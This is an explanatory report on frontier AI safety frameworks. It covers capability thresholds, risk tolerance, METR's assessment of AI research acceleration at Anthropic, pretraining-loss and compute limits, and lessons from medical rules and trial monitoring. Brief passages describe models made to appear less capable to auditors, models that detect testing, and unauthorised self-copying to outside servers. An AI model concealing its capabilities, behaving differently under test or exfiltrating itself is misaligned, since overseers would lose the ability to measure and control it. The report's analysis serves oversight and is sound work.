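|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Filters on dangerous requests, vetting of users exempt from them, searches for jailbreaks, protection of the weights | Not automatically |
| OpenAI ("High") | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create known biological or chemical threats | Security controls, and protections against misuse before outside release | It stops release until the safeguards are good enough |
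| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Security against theft of the weights, at a level that depends on the capability | The threshold includes no rule for stopping |

The thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" leave a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI at least specifies a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. This matters because a company that compares each model only with the previous one can find every improvement small, even when their total is large.

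OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a model at the higher level, "Critical", could open new ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework did not yet specify what the company would do about a Critical model. OpenAI's pause on some Astra work in August 2026 shows that the Critical threshold can affect development as well as release.

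Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet that standard for basic biological weapons but does not guarantee it. It promises to delay development only if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

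None of these frameworks gives a number for how much risk is acceptable. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI came fairly close by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

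The companies also set no clear numerical standards for their safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. A company whose model crossed a threshold could therefore add weak safeguards and still claim to have followed its framework.

The scores measure what companies have written, not how safely they behave. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. SaferAI, the non-profit that made the assessment, helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. But readers can easily check the finding about risk tolerance by looking for a probability in each framework.

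### What other industries can measure

British safety regulators put numbers on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues describe the limits for nuclear plants, where a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

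Most regulators seem to have copied these numbers from other industries or countries rather than derived them from a formula that everyone accepts, and few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The highest acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. AI regulators can therefore choose a number without first finding a uniquely correct one.

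A threshold also needs a way of checking whether a developer meets it, which is easier in other industries. Aircraft engineers measure how often parts fail and use those rates to calculate the risk for the whole aircraft, because testing it directly would take billions of hours of flight. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. This calculation does not work for two copies of an AI model, because a prompt that gets past one will probably get past the other.

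A flight-hour is also a clear unit, and AI has no agreed equivalent. If a model carried out a billion tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in a billion per task would mean about one serious failure a day. American nuclear regulators can also limit the area they consider, to within 1 mile of a plant for individual deaths and within 50 miles for society as a whole, but someone can misuse an AI model to cause harm almost anywhere.

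AI developers have some of what they would need to write a threshold for cyberattacks in advance, including repeatable tests and records of past crimes. They have much less for engineered pandemics or loss of control.

But they could borrow the British system's three bands before they have precise numbers, because a developer would only need to know which band its risk falls in. In the middle band, it would have to adopt every safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Critics say this standard is vague and can stifle innovation. It is unclear, for example, whether a company would have to spend $30 million on a safeguard that prevents $10 million of expected harm.

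### Red lines and early warnings

A red line is a prohibition that applies whatever the benefits of crossing it. The top band of the British system is similar, since an operator cannot justify an unacceptable risk by saying it would be expensive to reduce. The EU's AI Act also bans some uses of AI because it classes their risk as "unacceptable".

Red lines make sense where weighing the costs and benefits would nearly always give the same answer, and where people under pressure would be tempted to make exceptions. They work best for behaviour that others can observe. A developer could forbid its models to copy themselves to outside servers without permission, and could check its logs for violations. A ban on any model that makes a pandemic more likely would be much harder to apply, because many useful models might raise the chance slightly and nobody could measure by how much. A red line also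 prevents people from crossing it in the rare cases where doing so would do good. For example, a ban on using AI to find unknown flaws in power-grid software would stop the grid's own engineers from using it to find and fix them.

An early-warning threshold leaves more room for error because it is set below the level of real concern, which gives developers time to prepare. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety measures before a model reaches one of its critical levels. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

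How low to set the warning depends on how fast models improve and how long the safeguards take to build. In the 32-step network attack, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11 steps on average in November 2025, Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview completed 22 in April, a gain of about 2.5 steps a month. Suppose the safeguards take four months to build. Models would gain about 10 steps in that time, so if the danger begins at an average of 22 steps, the warning should be set at about 12.

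But models improve in jumps. If the warning level had been 12 steps, Opus 4.5 would have fallen just short of it, and the warning would have come with Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview. A level of 11 steps would have given more than four months' notice. Developers should therefore set the warning level low enough to allow for a large jump between models, although a lower level will also produce more false alarms.

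### The case for rules

The best argument for writing a rule in advance is that people choose it before they know what they would lose by following it. Once a company has trained an expensive model and announced a launch date, its executives have strong reasons to decide that the risk is acceptable. They can still break a published rule, but they then have to explain why. Without a rule, they would only have to conclude that the benefits outweigh the risk.

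Rules also make a company's behaviour more predictable. Safety staff can start building the required safeguards before the model is ready, and customers can plan for a delay. Competitors can see what a company has promised and may be more willing to promise the same. This matters for Anthropic, which makes some of its commitments depend on what its competitors do.

The two models that completed the network attack in early 2026 were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI had a cyber threshold, classed GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and published its test results. Anthropic had no such threshold, although Mythos Preview did better in the test. Anthropic still released the model only to a select group at first, so a company can be careful without a threshold. But outsiders could not have predicted that decision from Anthropic's policy, or used the policy to check whether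 the restrictions were strict enough.

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But the law sets no common minimum, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Strict rules can also discourage honesty. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's concern that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

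A shared minimum threshold would stop companies from competing to promise less, and independent testers would make it harder for them to avoid declaring that a model had crossed it. Anterola and colleagues note that outsiders could already run much of their proposed cyber test, but no existing body has the power to enforce a common threshold.

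## Telling whether a threshold has been crossed

A developer can define a threshold carefully and still not know whether its models have crossed it. The best-documented case is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In 2026, outside evaluators examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and could conclude only that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold.

### What counts as a doubling

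Anthropic's policy calls the threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced models, though she did not work on its study of Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, breaks the July 2026 version of the threshold into two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
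- The company can plausibly attribute the change to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Whether the first condition is met depends on the choice of baseline. Anthropic adapted its capabilities index from one designed by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the original index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. If progress then sped up by another 90% in late 2025, it would be 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding period but 3.6 times as fast as before April 2024. Under Anthropic's wording, the baseline is the fastest earlier rate, so the lower figure applies. Someone must also decide when AI began to contribute "much". A late date includes AI-assisted progress in the baseline, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

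Cotra roughly estimates that researchers would now have to work about ten times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Capabilities, Cotra reasons, grow through larger training runs and through algorithms that get more out of the same computation. If only the algorithms improve faster, doubling the overall pace requires them to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output with the same computing power for experiments takes nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out first, which raises the requirement further.

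### What Anthropic and METR reported

Anthropic's first argument that it was far from this danger, in its February risk report, relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The survey's sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

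Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August, covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's main software. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) suggests that it was less confident than before, because its best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

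The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

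METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold measures how fast capabilities are improving, and an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

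A companion study looked at the pace of Anthropic's progress in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment. Some of the scores were for unreleased models, and METR did not run its own tests on those models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

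The table collects the estimates that Brinsa and Bot Mutiny report from METR's work. It also includes an earlier range that Anthropic gave when it announced Mythos Preview in April, as reported in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capabilities index, April 2026 | 1.86 to 4.28 |
| A leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
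| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| An analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The "other assumptions" mainly concern how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. The 1.4 figure may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

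Outsiders who looked only at released models would have seen less acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

The evidence for the second condition, that AI is the cause, is weaker. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share of the increase. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, close to Cotra's estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose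 evidence.

The wording of this condition could determine whether the threshold has been crossed. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.72 times as fast. At the same share, a policy that required AI alone to double the pace would not reach its threshold until overall progress was 2.25 times as fast. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's policy is less strict, because it requires overall progress to double and AI to be a plausible cause.

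### What the public could not check

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

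That concern is reasonable, particularly for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down, because details of how one developer doubled its pace could help others do the same. But the redactions made METR's work harder to check, as Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged. The removed material included METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, so outsiders can examine part of the case for the first condition and very little of the case for the second. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

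Anthropic also had to consider investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In early November, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, read METR's public report the same week and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

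### A sharp line and a blurred measurement

"Not yet by a factor of 2" could be correct but misleading. An estimate of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold, while METR's 95% interval for the index runs from 21% below its best estimate to 47% above it. If we treat that interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 1.9 leaves about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. The real uncertainty is greater, because the interval covers only errors in the models' scores and not the choice of models.

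A threshold therefore needs both a number and a rule for deciding whether an uncertain measurement has crossed it. The next table shows three possible rules and the best estimate at which the threshold would count as crossed under each, assuming the measurement's proportional uncertainty stays the same as METR's.

| Declare a crossing when | Best estimate needed |
|---|---|
| The top of the interval is above 2 | About 1.4 |
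| The best estimate is above 2 | 2 |
| The bottom of the interval is above 2 | About 2.5 |

With a best estimate of 1.9, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold under the first rule but not under the other two. Depending on the rule, the effective threshold can be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.5, which matters more than whether the official number is 2 or 2.2. The right rule depends on the response that crossing the threshold triggers. If the response is only more testing and preparation, a false alarm does little harm and the first rule makes sense. If it is a long halt to training, waiting for stronger evidence is justified.

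Anthropic's wording favours declaring early, because it covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. A company that "may imminently meet" such a threshold has therefore almost met it, although "may" is weaker than a firm expectation. Expectations are also unreliable. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

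Delay makes the problem worse. Almost four months passed between 15 July, the last day the August report covered, and METR's finding that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. In that time, a developer working at twice the old pace makes progress that would previously have taken more than seven months. More data would have narrowed the range but delayed the answer, making it less useful as a warning.

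### Pretraining loss as a limit

Pretraining loss might be an easier measure to read. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss "and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is

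loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 1.39. If the probability is 1/2, the loss is 0.69. Researchers also use "perplexity", which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, the same as for a model choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

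Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on internal code that the company had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Loss can keep falling after a model has solved every task in a benchmark, so it does not become obsolete as a measure the way Anthropic's task-based tests did.

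However, pretraining loss does not reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit set just below GPT-4o's loss would have let OpenAI build o3 without crossing it. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss on OpenAI's graph also changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models learned to reason through hard problems in that time.

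Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes his own company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he is more doubtful about basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would encourage developers to get more out of that stage, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the wait to find better ways to train.

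Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the result of that second problem an overhang, a stock of improvements that a developer has discovered but not yet used. Someone could steal them, or the developer could use them all at once when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, though they would prefer a limit that also covered research on better training methods. They argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time was worth, and that developers might lift the limit gradually or never.

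Comparing developers is also difficult because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 2,600. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000, the loss per token is 2.0 for the first and 2.6 for the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

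Deciding where to set the loss limit is harder. Pachocki acknowledged that loss is detached from tests that developers can act on, and that nobody knows how low it can fall. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Without such predictions, a loss limit can slow progress in general, but it cannot show that a model within the limit is safe. It seems most useful as one of several measures, alongside capability tests.

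### Why compute thresholds have weakened

More efficient training similarly weakens compute thresholds. A model's capability depends roughly on the amount of computation used to train it multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it, but a compute threshold restricts only the amount.

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Some of the world's most capable models may therefore fall outside the definition, depending on how Kaplan and the law count operations. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ is more likely to include them.

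AI that speeds up research on training methods would make any fixed compute threshold go out of date sooner. If training efficiency triples every year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in just over two years. If efficiency improved 2.5 times as fast, the low end of Cotra's estimate for a doubling of overall progress, that would happen in about ten months.

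A developer knows whether a planned model will cross a compute threshold, but outsiders know much less. Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on them could have wrongly concluded that a model was covered. Compute is still worth monitoring because it is, in Kaplan's words, "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even if it is a poor guide to any one model's abilities.

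### How thresholds give way

A developer can avoid crossing a capability threshold by making its model appear less capable than it is. In a deliberately silly example from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any test text that contains one. Auditors would notice that, but a company could also add training data that raises the measured loss, or train its model to predict something other than the next token. Either change might have a legitimate purpose. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

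A developer can also interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour. Anthropic's August report is a mild example, since the company gave METR the less favourable private wording and let METR describe the difference. Its incentives were also mixed, because declaring a crossing might have worried investors or committed the company to costly steps, but would have supported Amodei's September call for the industry to slow down. The problem is that the same company chose the baseline, made the measurement and decided how to describe a result just below the threshold.

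Rewriting the policy is a more open way to move a threshold, and it is sometimes justified. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates since February to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, along with changes to the rules on redaction and review. In May, METR said Anthropic's argument had overlooked acceleration short of full automation, and a developer might need to revise how it judges this risk in response to such criticism. A threshold is also useless if it depends on tests that have become too easy for current models. But revising a threshold when a model is close to it makes it hard to tell whether the risk has changed or only the definition. To address this, a developer could judge its current models against both the old and the new wording and publish both results.

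In February 2026 Anthropic went further and weakened the response itself by withdrawing its pledge to pause. It still promises to delay, but that promise depends partly on clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic's own position is already uncertain, and its competitors' positions are harder to measure because their best models may be unreleased. If METR could not settle Anthropic's position after 11 weeks inside the company, Anthropic is unlikely to know its competitors' positions precisely.

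OpenAI's framework of April 2025 introduced a similar clause, which allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company reasoned that such a release would increase the danger to the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

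The reasoning is sound for a single decision but dangerous as a general rule. A safeguard averts less harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, and the share of harm averted helps determine when to act. But if every developer needs only to be somewhat more careful than the least careful one, that developer sets the standard for all of them, and each one that relaxes its safeguards gives the others a reason to do the same. The requirement to announce the change helps because outsiders can then dispute the claim about the rival before other developers copy the change.

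Finally, a response can fail after a developer has decided on it. In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with the models, 133 million in all, until April 2026, and that Anthropic did not notice the gap for 11 months. Checking whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore needs to include checking that the promised safeguards are running.

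## Choosing between a rule and a judgement

Thresholds go out of date and developers can rewrite them, so some decisions may be better left to people who weigh all the evidence in each case. Psychologists and doctors have compared rules with judgement for decades, and neither approach is always better.

### What a rule can miss

A rule covers only what its authors thought of. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that usually predicts correctly whether a man will go to the cinema this week. Someone who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs. A new AI capability can also fall outside the existing rules. Anthropic's safety framework had no threshold for cyberattacks in April 2026, when the company announced a model that had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

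A rule's wording can also cover too much. Anthropic has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support to make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview acknowledges that, on a very literal reading, many models already cross this threshold because they make such teams more productive in general. Anthropic instead went by the threshold's purpose, which was to catch a change as large as constant access to a world-leading expert, and concluded that Mythos Preview fell short. That was sensible, because a threshold that nearly every model crosses would be useless. But a company that can interpret its own rule this way could also use that freedom to dismiss an inconvenient result.

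Judgement can also combine weak signals. In an invented example, 1% of models like a new one are dangerous, and the developer will hold a model back if the chance of danger is above 5%. The new model shows three slightly odd signs: a test score just under the limit, an unexplained entry in the logs and a worried note from an outside tester. Each is three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Any one of them raises the chance of danger to about 3%, so a rule that checked them separately would never hold the model back. Together they raise it to about 21%, provided they are independent. If all three came from the same faulty test, they should count only once, and the chance would still be about 3%. A rule could add up the signals too, but whoever wrote it would have to know beforehand which ones to look for.

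### Formulas against experts

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies in which experts and a mechanical method, such as a statistical formula, both predicted the same thing about people's health or behaviour. The mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. The mechanical methods were still more accurate when the experts were experienced, and their advantage was larger when the experts had information from interviews.

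One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer from the same facts, which experts often fail to do. Experts also make too many exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who can override a formula make more wrong corrections than right ones.

These are good reasons to use a tested formula where one exists. But the studies compared ways of answering questions that somebody had already framed and whose outcomes researchers could look up. They did not test who is better at noticing a new kind of problem.

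Some apparent differences in skill are also differences in caution. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) finds that where rules and doctors' judgement gave different results, it was probably because they used different thresholds for calling a patient ill. The better method for a particular disease then depends on the benefit of a correct diagnosis and the harm of a false one. Similarly, if a safety committee withholds twice as many models as a rule would, it will probably miss fewer dangers, even if its members have no special insight. A fair test would first adjust the rule until it raised as many false alarms as the committee did.

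### Protocols on the ward

A better prediction helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment, so doctors have also tested rules for what to do. The best-known case is a protocol for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Early Goal-Directed Therapy in the Treatment of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Rivers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2001) reports a trial that randomly assigned 263 patients at one American emergency department to standard care or to six hours of treatment with numerical targets. Under the protocol, staff gave fluids until the pressure in a large vein near the heart reached a set range, then drugs to correct blood pressure. If the oxygen level in the blood returning to the heart stayed below 70%, they gave transfusions and then a drug to strengthen the heartbeat. In hospital, 30.5% of the protocol patients died, compared with 46.5% of those given standard care.

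*A Randomized Trial of Protocol-Based Care for Early Septic Shock* (ProCESS Investigators, 2014) tested the protocol again on 1,341 patients at 31 American emergency departments. Doctors treated one group under the original protocol, a second under a simpler protocol, and a third according to their own judgement.

| Care in the first six hours | Patients | Died within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Original protocol | 439 | 21.0% |
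| Simpler protocol | 446 | 18.2% |
| Doctors' usual care | 456 | 18.9% |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Usual care had probably improved since 2001, partly because of the first trial. About three-quarters of the patients in each group had received antibiotics before the researchers assigned them to a treatment, so doctors using their own judgement were already doing much of what probably made the protocol useful. A protocol can improve care where practice is poor but add nothing once practice has caught up. The first trial may also have exaggerated the benefit, since it covered only one hospital.

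Even a good rule doesn't help if people ignore it. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005) describes the MERIT trial, which randomly divided 23 Australian hospitals into two groups. Twelve introduced an emergency team that staff were to call whenever a patient met fixed criteria, such as a pulse above 140 or more than 36 breaths a minute. The other 11 carried on as before. Over six months, staff made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new team and 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions in the first group and 5.9 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

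The teams may have been ineffective, or staff may have called them too rarely. Staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The trial therefore provides a good deal of evidence about what happens when a hospital simply introduces the criteria, but little about how well they would work if everyone followed them.

The MERIT criteria also left room for judgement. Staff who were seriously worried about a patient could call the team even if the patient met none of the numerical limits. If a patient did meet a limit, staff were supposed to call even if they felt confident that the patient was fine.

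### Triage by rule

Much medical triage also follows rules. After disasters, many American emergency crews use START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, devised in the 1980s. It is meant to take less than a minute for each casualty. The rescuer goes through these steps in order and stops at the first that gives a category:

1. A casualty who can walk is "minor".
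2. If a casualty is not breathing, the rescuer opens the airway. If breathing starts, the casualty is "immediate". If not, the rescuer treats the casualty as dead and moves on.
3. A casualty who takes more than 30 breaths a minute is "immediate".
4. So is one who has no pulse at the wrist, or whose fingernail takes more than two seconds to regain its colour after the rescuer presses it.
5. A casualty who cannot follow simple commands is "immediate". Anyone left is "delayed".

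Hospitals have more time and can use finer categories. With the Emergency Severity Index, which is common in American emergency departments, a nurse gives each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5:

1. A patient who needs life-saving treatment at once is level 1.
2. A patient who is at high risk, newly confused or drowsy, or in severe pain or distress is level 2.
3. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources the patient will need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs. None means level 5 and one means level 4.
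4. If the patient will need two or more, the nurse checks the heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen. Normal results mean level 3. If any result is in the danger zone, the nurse considers level 2.

START leaves the rescuer little discretion, whereas the Emergency Severity Index sets out which judgements the nurse makes and in what order. Both produce false alarms (over-triage) and missed dangers (under-triage). In *Does START Triage Work?*, Kahn, Schultz and colleagues (2009) compared the categories that rescuers gave 148 people after a train crash in California with their hospital outcomes. In *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) did something similar for 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments.

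| System | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| START, one train crash | 53% | 2% |
| Emergency Severity Index, 21 departments | 29% | 3% |

Only 2 of the 22 casualties put in the "immediate" category after the crash turned out to belong there. The Emergency Severity Index's low rate of under-triage is less reassuring than it looks, because most patients in an emergency department are not seriously ill. Nurses put only 66% of the patients who needed life-saving treatment in the top two levels.

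Doctors accept many false alarms. The American College of Surgeons has treated over-triage of 25% to 35% as acceptable if it keeps under-triage of injured patients below 5%. These errors are easier to accept because hospitals examine casualties again when they arrive. A wrong category therefore usually means a wasted ambulance place or a short delay, although either can be serious when there are too few ambulances. By contrast, a developer that wrongly withholds a model may not find out for months.

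### Deciding when to stop a trial

Clinical trials offer a closer parallel to withdrawing a model, because someone has to decide whether to stop a treatment before all the evidence is in. Large trials usually have a monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians. The board sees how each treatment group is doing, while the researchers running the trial do not, and recommends whether to continue.

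The board should not stop the trial as soon as one treatment looks better. If two treatments are equally good, a single analysis at the usual 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. With five analyses during the trial, the chance of at least one such false finding is about 14%. Statisticians therefore set a stopping boundary that requires much stronger evidence early in the trial. Under the widely used O'Brien–Fleming method with five analyses, the difference at the first analysis must be so large that chance alone would produce one like it only about 5 times in a million. By the last analysis, the threshold has relaxed to 4 times in 100.

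The board considers the boundary but does not have to follow it. In 2002 the board of the Women's Health Initiative recommended stopping a trial of hormone therapy in 16,608 women after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up. The breast cancer results had crossed the boundary for harm, and an index combining several serious outcomes also showed more harm than benefit.

The board of the CHARM trials, which tested the heart-failure drug candesartan, let them continue even though an early difference in deaths had crossed the boundary for stopping early for benefit (Pocock, Wang and colleagues, *American Heart Journal*, 2005). By the end, 23% of patients on the drug and 25% of those on the placebo had died, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. If the board had followed the boundary automatically, doctors would have had an exaggerated idea of how well the drug worked.

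AI developers face the problem of repeated analyses in reverse, because they can adjust a model and retest it until it passes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a test. If a developer tests five dangerous versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 41%. A release rule should therefore account for every attempt, not just the last.

### What carries over to AI

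The medical rules that predict well are accurate because researchers tuned them on thousands of similar patients whose outcomes they knew. AI developers have no comparable record of past cases. A developer also wants its model to pass, and the model may detect that it is being tested, whereas patients do not try to pass a diagnostic test.

The finding that formulas predict better than experts only weakly supports any particular AI threshold, because there is no record of outcomes to base the threshold on. This is not a reason to rely on AI experts instead, since they have no such record to learn from either.

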